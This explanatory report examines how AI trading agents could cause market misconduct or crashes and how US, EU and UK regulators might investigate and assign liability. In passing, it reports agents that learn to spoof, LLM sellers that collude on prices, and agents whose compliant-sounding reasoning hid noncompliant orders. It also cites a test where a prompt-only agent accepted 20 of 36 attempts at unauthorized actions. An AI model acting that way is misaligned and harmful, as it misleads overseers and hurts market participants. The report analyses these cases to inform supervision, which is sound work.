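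An investigator would therefore have to gather evidence from several places. The broker knows which accounts it opened for agents, the AI company may have a log of what its model received and wrote, and the customer has the instructions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists five things needed to reconstruct a decision: the inputs with their times, the model's reasoning, the version in use, the link between the order and its purpose, and any human intervention. None of the studies it reviewed recorded all five. Those studies mostly covered research systems, and a careful trading firm could keep better records, but the finding suggests that systems don't keep complete records by default.

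An investigator with good records could test whether an illegal tip influenced an AI agent's trade by running the agent 100 times with the tip and 100 times without it, which is impossible with a human trader. If the agent bought the shares 90 times with the tip and 10 times without it, the tip almost certainly mattered. A single rerun would prove much less, because the advanced models in one test that the survey describes gave repeatable results only 50% to 96% of the time. The method also requires the AI company to have kept the old model.

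### How quickly do investigators act?

Regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 crash and five years to charge Sarao, even though they had records of who made every E-mini trade. The CME had contacted Sarao about his orders around the time of the crash, but he kept trading for years. The Emulex case took the SEC six days, but that case involved an obviously false document and one person who had profited from it.

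Misconduct by an AI agent would probably resemble the slow cases, because an investigator would have to explain a pattern in thousands of orders and then show what the people behind the program knew. The delay would matter more if the same model ran in many accounts, because they could all repeat the misconduct during the investigation.

Regulators also have to choose to bring cases. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, that enforcement against brokers had fallen almost 30% from 2024 to 2025, according to *Letter to SEC on enforcement* (2026). Atkins replied that he wasn't sure what data she was using. The number of cases doesn't show how serious they were, but a decline wouldn't encourage firms to spend more on supervising agents.

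### Three cases

Most laws on market misconduct assume that a person decided to act. Three cases show how well these laws work when a program made the decision.

| Case | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| An agent spoofs without instruction | Spoofing requires intent, so a charge over weak controls is more likely | Regulators can fine someone for misleading orders without proving intent |
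| Agents collude without communicating | Probably legal without an agreement | Probably legal without an agreement or some form of contact |
| An agent trades on inside information | Depends largely on what people at the firm knew | Regulators may presume that a holder of the information who trades has used it |

**An agent that spoofs.** US futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." The CFTC has said recklessness isn't enough. In stocks, authorities rely on broader bans on manipulation and fraud, which also depend on a person's state of mind.

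Prosecutors have proved intent from a program's design. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, went to prison after a jury convicted him in 2015 of spoofing with software. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had wanted large orders that would move the market but avoid being filled. A reinforcement-learning program trained only to make a profit could learn to spoof without any such instruction, so its owner could truthfully say that nobody had asked for it.

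That defense gets weaker if an exchange warns a firm that its program appears to be spoofing and the firm leaves it running because it makes money. A prosecutor then has much better evidence of intent. The CME's rules also prohibit sending orders with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading, so the exchange can punish some conduct that a criminal court couldn't.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK copied into its own law, can treat orders as manipulation whatever the trader intended. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply or demand, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and follows an accepted market practice. A regulator could therefore fine a firm whose program learned to spoof on its own, though criminal penalties generally require intent.

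US, EU and UK law all have trouble with AI agents that collude. US antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts don't treat similar behavior alone as an agreement. EU and UK law also covers looser "concerted practices," but firms may still watch their competitors and adapt to them independently. Two programs can learn to trade less aggressively by reacting to the same price, without any agreement or contact, and their owners may not know.

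If learning programs colluded, they would leave a suspicious price pattern but no phone calls between traders. Investigators had both in an earlier Nasdaq case. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that market makers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The pattern raised the suspicion of collusion, and the US Justice Department also had recordings of traders pressing one another to keep to the convention.

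Firms that use the same software are easier to hold liable. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, alleging that landlords shared private data through it and so avoided competing. The same argument might work if rival traders knowingly fed their private positions to a shared trading agent. It would be much harder to make against firms that merely bought access to the same LLM.

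Reading what the agents write wouldn't be enough to establish misconduct either. In one experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the model whose written reasoning was most faithful to its behavior still kept prices above the competitive level. In a simulated auction, though, LLM sellers colluded less when they were subject to regulatory oversight, so visible monitoring might discourage some collusion that the law can't punish.

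A manager who gives an AI agent secret information about a merger and tells it to trade breaks the law, just as they would by trading without an agent. The case is more difficult when the agent finds the information itself in the company's email and buys the shares.

In the US, insider trading is a form of fraud, so the authorities have to show that someone knew the information was secret and wrongly traded on it. A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees know, but no court seems to have decided whether that extends to information that only its software has processed. A firm can defend itself by showing that whoever made the trading decision didn't have the information, and that it had reasonable policies to keep it from them. That would be hard to argue if the decision was made by an agent with access to everyone's email. Brokers and investment advisers must also have policies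 to prevent the misuse of inside information, and the SEC can punish them for poor ones without proving an illegal trade.

The EU's top court ruled in 2009 that a person who holds inside information and trades is presumed to have used it, though they can rebut the presumption. This helps regulators, but they still have to show that the firm held the information. UK civil law is similar. The UK's criminal offense of insider dealing applies only to individuals, so neither an AI agent nor the company that owns it could commit the offense.

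### Who answers for the agent?

When nobody intended the misconduct, US regulators would probably turn to the broker's duty to supervise. The SEC can punish a broker for failing to supervise reasonably, but only if a person under the broker's supervision broke securities law. Software isn't a person, and if the agent's spoofing wasn't an offense because nobody intended it, the broker may have had no violation to prevent.

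Other rules don't require proof of intent, so the SEC could charge Knight over its controls without showing that anyone meant to send bad orders. FINRA, the industry body that polices US brokers, requires them to have a reasonable system of supervision whether or not anyone commits fraud. Its latest annual report, published in December 2025, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time and reminded firms that they remain responsible when they use generative AI, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report recommends narrow permissions, a record of the agent's actions and a human check before an agent acts, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. These are recommendations, and Robinhood already lets customers' outside agents trade without a human check.

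A firm that only told its agent to obey the law would have a weak defense. In a simulation covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant didn't necessarily place compliant orders. In another test, an agent with its rules written into the prompt accepted 20 of 36 attempts to make it take unauthorized actions. A design in which separate software checked each action accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate actions. The test was small, but it gives regulators a reasonable idea of what adequate supervision could look like.

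The UK makes it easier to hold an individual responsible. Senior managers at financial firms have defined areas of responsibility, and the FCA can penalize one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Under ESMA's guidance, a firm in the EU remains fully responsible for an algorithm it gets from an outside supplier.

The biggest gap involves retail customers' agents. Suppose a customer tells an agent to make as much money as it can, and the agent manipulates the price of a small stock. The customer did not intend the manipulation and, in the US, has no duty to supervise the agent. The US broker must still control its orders and report suspicious ones, but may never have seen the instructions. In the EU, a regulator could in principle fine the customer, since the ban on misleading orders applies to everyone, though that would seem harsh if the customer had no idea what the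 agent was doing.

The AI developer is even further removed from the trading. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written custom trading software for Sarao, with helping him spoof. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict in 2019, and prosecutors dropped the case. Thakkar had built a feature for one trader, whereas a company that sells a general-purpose LLM to millions of people has a much weaker connection to any one trade.

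In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent Atkins 13 questions about these gaps. They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer brings an outside agent, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had studied herding by similar agents. They asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported finding no public reply by August 13. The SEC didn't have to answer, and it could have replied privately.

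The same blog reports that Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. This principle is clear when a broker builds the agent, but less helpful when the broker supplies the account, an AI company supplies the model and the customer connects them, because each can say that someone else deployed it.

### Can supervisors catch up?

Breeden said in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human can't realistically approve everything agents do. Central banks have started by studying how agents behave. In April the Bank of England said it was working with other countries to test whether agents might herd during a selloff, and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

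The work became public in June as Project Logos, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will put LLM agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. In June, the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no results. Because the project studies portfolio managers, it should be more informative about agents crowding into the same investments over weeks than about a ten-minute crash.

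Supervisors could use AI themselves. Breeden suggests that agents could combine many kinds of data to look for what might go wrong, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how firms react to one another. Surveillance teams could also use AI to sort through alerts. But software trained on past cases is best at finding similar ones, and there are few past cases of programs colluding without communicating.

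Better software also can't make up for a missing record. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records coordination between agents at different firms in a live market, and no single firm could make such a record. The CAT already covers every broker, so adding a field that marks orders placed by AI agents would let regulators measure how often agents sell together. The SEC has a partial precedent in its rule that anyone who trades $20 million of shares in a day must register for an identification number and give it to their brokers.

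The field would do little to catch spoofing, because a manipulator would leave it blank. It would still work for detecting herding, because ordinary customers using a broker's official agent accounts have no reason to hide, and the broker could fill in the field for them. However, the SEC's November proposal would have firms report substantially the same data as now.

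## Could a crash started by AI agents become a financial crisis?

A slow investigation does little harm if the market has already recovered, as it had within about half an hour in 2010. Lenders and clearing houses typically work out once or twice a day how much collateral a borrower owes, so a price that falls at 2:40 and recovers by 3:10 rarely leads to a demand for cash.

Small investors' agents mostly trade with their owners' cash, so their losses couldn't bring down a lender. But if their sales pushed prices down and prices stayed there, people who had bought the same assets with borrowed money could be hurt.

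### How a loss turns into a forced sale

Suppose some hedge funds own $100 billion of government bonds, bought with $20 billion of their own money and $80 billion of loans. Their lenders let them hold bonds worth up to five times the funds' own money. Bad news then lowers the bonds' price by 2%, and every $8 billion of sales lowers it by another 1%.

| Round | Price falls by | Funds' own money left | Bonds they may hold | Bonds they must sell |
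|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $18.0 billion | $90.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 2 | 1% | $17.1 billion | $85.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | 0.45% | $16.7 billion | $83.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 4 | 0.19% | $16.6 billion | $82.8 billion | $0.6 billion |

The sales shrink each time, and the price ends up about 3.7% lower, almost double the original fall. Without loans, the funds would have lost 2% and would not have needed to sell.

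Bond dealers normally buy from funds like these and resell later. If dealers buy less, as market makers tend to when prices swing, the same sales could move the price twice as far. In that case, the price would end up about 10% lower, the funds would lose around 40% of their own money, and the selling would stop only because the funds had far fewer bonds left.

The size of each fall compared with the one before is roughly

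κ = (leverage − 1) × value of holdings × price fall per dollar sold

where leverage is the value of the holdings divided by the funds' own money. In the example, κ is 0.5 with dealers and 1 without them. In Kohli's model of household portfolios, which had no loans, it never got above 0.06. Borrowed money is the main reason for the difference.

Withdrawals can start the same loop without any loans. A mutual fund pays departing investors that day's price, but the cost of selling assets quickly falls mostly on those who stay, so anyone who expects others to leave has a reason to leave first. Bank depositors have a similar incentive. In March 2023, in a run that did not involve AI agents, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits.

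### 1987, 2022 and 2025

Kohli compared household agents' selling rules to the portfolio insurance of October 1987, which used formulas to calculate how many stock-index futures a pension fund should sell as share prices fell, in order to cap its losses. US shares fell about 10% from October 14 to 16. According to the presidential commission that investigated, the formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales over those three days, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more selling was coming and sold first.

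On Monday, October 19, the insured funds sold almost $4 billion of futures and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The formulas led these funds to sell heavily regardless of price, but they can't be the whole explanation, because shares also plunged in countries where few investors used them.

The 1987 crash threatened to become a wider crisis because of the payments it triggered. Clearing houses demanded about ten times the usual collateral, and on October 20 two big brokers waited hours for around $1.5 billion they were owed. Banks had reason to doubt whether brokers could repay them. That morning the Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply cash to the financial system and pressed banks to keep lending. Several large companies also announced they would buy back their own shares. The Dow rose 6% that day and 10% the next, and the US economy did not go into recession.

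The 2022 crisis in UK government bonds, known as gilts, involved much less automation. Pension schemes had borrowed to hold more gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Gilts gain value when interest rates fall, which is also when pension promises become more expensive to meet. On September 23, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The interest rate on 30-year gilts rose by as much as 1.6 percentage points in a few days, enough to cut the price of a typical 30-year bond by about a quarter.

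The LDI funds had to find collateral or sell gilts, and their sales pushed prices down further. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that the funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, while only about £12 billion normally traded each day. On September 28, the fourth trading day, the Bank promised to buy up to £65 billion. It bought £19.3 billion and had resold all of it by the following January.

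Delay caused the damage in this case, because many pension schemes had enough money to support their funds but needed days to approve the transfer and sell other assets. An agent with permission to move the cash could have prevented some of the forced sales.

The crypto crash of October 10, 2025, was almost entirely automatic. On most crypto exchanges, a customer can put up $100 to hold a $1,000 bet, and software closes the bet when the loss has nearly used up the $100, without anyone calling the customer first. After Trump's tariff threat, bitcoin fell by about 14% at its worst, and some smaller tokens briefly lost more than half their value. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of bets held by about 1.6 million customers, and nearly $17 billion of those bets were on rising prices.

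Two design choices made the crash worse. Binance, the largest exchange, valued some customers' collateral at the price in its own thin order book. A token called USDe, meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there but remained close to a dollar elsewhere, so the software closed bets that would have stayed open at a better price. Binance later paid around $283 million in compensation. Some exchanges also closed winning bets when losers couldn't pay, which left market makers with unprotected positions and a good reason to stop trading.

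The selling ended when most of the bets made with heavy borrowing were gone and buyers returned. No central bank stepped in. The crash stayed mostly within crypto because banks had lent little against these bets, and the worst of it came on a Friday after US stock markets had closed.

In these cases, the damage depended more on who had lent the money than on how fast prices fell. The crypto crash took minutes and hurt mainly the people who had placed the bets. The gilt crisis took days, but it threatened pension schemes, the lenders to their funds and the government's ability to borrow.

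### Would AI agents rush to withdraw?

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2025 working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), tested whether AI agents would start a run on an investment fund. Fifty investors each own one share, and 30 of them must choose whether to withdraw. Anyone who withdraws gets 1 immediately. Anyone who stays gets

2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W)

where W is the number who withdraw and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1.

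At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. Each investor should therefore stay if most others will. Whatever the others do, it is better to withdraw at strengths below 0.5 and to stay at strengths above about 0.77.

The economists used two kinds of agents. The reinforcement learners played 500,000 practice rounds. The LLM agents, separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, received the rules and the formula in a prompt and decided once. In a second version, a fund with strength 0.8 had an 80% chance of paying in full and a 20% chance of paying nothing, so the average payment was unchanged.

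| Fund's strength | Reinforcement learners | Reinforcement learners, fund may default | LLMs, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All withdraw | All withdraw | All withdraw |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | All withdraw up to about 0.56, none above | Nearly all withdraw | Some withdraw, some stay |
| Above 0.77 | None withdraw | Nearly all withdraw | None withdraw |

The reinforcement learners learned to withdraw from healthy funds because of the risk of default. Suppose a program has correctly learned that staying in a fund of strength 0.8 is worth 1.6 on average, while withdrawing always pays 1. Each default lowers its estimate of the value of staying by 10%, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, and withdrawing looks better. Five defaults in a row happen only about once in 3,000 tries, but the program gets many thousands of tries. After that it rarely stays, so it has few chances to correct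 the mistake.

This is the same kind of error as the "artificial stupidity" that made Dou and colleagues' programs trade too cautiously, except that their mistake made every program richer and this one makes them all poorer. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome a "lose-lose" equilibrium.

The LLMs ignored the default risk and calculated almost exactly how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake. Although they were copies of one model with the same prompt, they then made different predictions about what the others would do. Those that expected cooperation stayed, while those that treated the others' choices as a coin toss or planned for the worst case withdrew.

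When each LLM received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, the LLMs stopped disagreeing about strategy, and all of them withdrew only if their estimate was below a cutoff. When the fund's strength was 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. Noisy estimates made the reinforcement learners withdraw more than theory predicts, but didn't cause the near-total runs that default risk did.

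The economists measured fragility as the average share of investors who withdraw when the fund is strong enough that nobody should. For LLMs, fragility rose steadily as the fund's assets became harder to sell, almost exactly as theory predicts for rational investors. For reinforcement learners, it matched the theory only when their information was precise and the fund couldn't default.

The experiment is good evidence that how an agent learns can determine whether it joins a run on a fund. It is weaker evidence about how often real funds would face a run. A firm would probably notice if its program always withdrew from healthy funds, and could correct it by calculating the average payoff. The LLMs had an easier task than real investors, because the prompt gave them the exact formula and contained no alarming news. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a single unsourced headline made most LLMs sell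 everything.

### Would AI make a crisis faster?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their view, AI mostly worsens existing weaknesses: too much borrowing, too few buyers in a panic, and too little information about who owes what. They reach this conclusion using a model in which each firm has more reason to run if it expects others to run.

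Danielsson's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* describes how AI systems could turn a crash into a crisis. After a small shock, the best choice is to hold or buy, and AI systems would all quickly reach that conclusion and steady the price. But if a shock is large enough to threaten bankruptcy, they would all quickly conclude that it is best to sell before anyone else. A crisis that used to take days or weeks might then take minutes or hours. Markets would look calmer on most days but do much worse on the worst ones, as World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* also argues, so a regulator could easily mistake the calm for safety.

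The argument that a crash started by AI agents could become a financial crisis is strongest where firms have borrowed, because those that sell last can go bankrupt. During the gilt crisis, the Bank of England had three trading days to see what was happening and could phone the people involved. Responding within an hour would have been much harder.

The weaker part of Danielsson's argument is the assumption that AI systems will agree. The ECB's reinforcement learners did, but its LLMs made different choices even though they were identical. Danielsson also says that AI systems learn from one another's decisions through channels people can't see, and cites the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues. Those programs could see each other's prices, but a trading program usually sees only anonymous orders.

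Danielsson wants central banks to set up lending that starts automatically in a crisis, because a bank's AI might act before anyone could reach its chief executive by phone. This could have helped in 2022, when the funds needed cash for a few days. But firms that could count on automatic loans would have less reason to limit their borrowing. The trigger would also have to distinguish a panic from a real loss within minutes, which is the same problem that makes it hard to design a halt for AI agents.

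### Where regulators see the danger

The Bank of England's July report on financial stability contains more evidence about borrowing than about AI trading. When war in the Middle East drove up interest rates this spring, hedge funds cutting their debts made the swings in gilts (UK government bonds) larger. The market coped, partly because liability-driven investment (LDI) funds and money market funds had become more resilient. In November the Bank of England reported that similar selling had probably helped push up French government borrowing costs, with little effect on other countries. It still warned that in a severe crisis, hedge funds' sales could pass losses to the banks that lend to them.

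These findings, drawn from market data and conversations with traders, show that the loop in the table above already operates on a modest scale. Many of the hedge funds follow similar strategies in several countries, so they can sell together without sharing an AI model.

The Bank's view of trading agents is based mainly on reasoning about what could happen. In July it described the dangers of AI beyond cyberattacks as less immediate and, in some cases, more speculative. By November, according to Business Quarter, its Financial Policy Committee was warning that agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The committee also thought agents still had only a limited role in the financial system's most important functions.

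An October survey by the Bank and the FCA partly supports that judgment. It found 46% of firms had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control or how many of them trade.

Even so, the Bank seems less confident in existing rules than it was. In the Reuters article *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described Breeden's June speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

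The first shock may be more likely to come from AI companies' shares than from AI agents. The Bank found in July that hedge funds had borrowed much more to buy shares, that a few AI companies accounted for a good part of the market's rise, and that disappointing profits could set off a fall made worse by debt. But in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026), a senior International Monetary Fund (IMF) official, thought the rise didn't yet look like a classic bubble, because investors were still selling shares in some technology companies while buying shares in others.

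Adrian's main concern about trading is that automation will spread from shares and currencies to markets with fewer buyers and weaker safeguards, such as those for many bonds and private loans. Kill switches and circuit breakers may not work as well there. He argues from the structure of these markets and offered no data on agents. The gilt crisis fits his argument well, though, because only a central bank's purchases stopped the fall in prices.

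The Financial Stability Board has concentrated on individual firms, with 12 practices for responsible use of AI that cover management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter. In October 2025 the Board reported that most national authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI, so its advice is based on fairly limited data. The practices would help prevent another failure like Knight Capital's, but they would do much less to prevent a loop of forced sales, because most of the funds that sold in 1987 and 2022 were following their own risk rules.

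### The case that AI makes markets safer

Some people expect AI to make markets safer by adding liquidity and making prices more accurate. Danielsson rejects the related view that AI is only the latest of many technologies that have changed finance without creating new dangers.

The best real-world evidence for the optimists comes from older trading programs. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that as automated trading grew on the New York Stock Exchange, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares. LLM traders have also kept prices close to an asset's value in several experiments, though mostly when they had good information and traded a simple asset.

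Those gains are real but come mainly from ordinary days. A narrow gap between buying and selling prices on a quiet day is a poor guide to how many shares anyone will buy during a panic. In 2010 and 2014, the fast firms were reluctant to take on more risk just when other traders most needed them to. The optimists and Danielsson could therefore both be right, with cheaper trading most of the time and worse crashes now and then.

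The optimists have a stronger argument about agents that trade with their owners' own cash. These agents face no demands for collateral and can buy when borrowers are selling at any price. A long-term saver's agent with instructions to buy cheap shares could be one of the steadiest buyers in a crash, unless a false headline or a stop-loss made it sell. It would lose that advantage if it traded with borrowed money, so brokers could do a lot to keep agents from deepening a crisis by limiting how much they can borrow.
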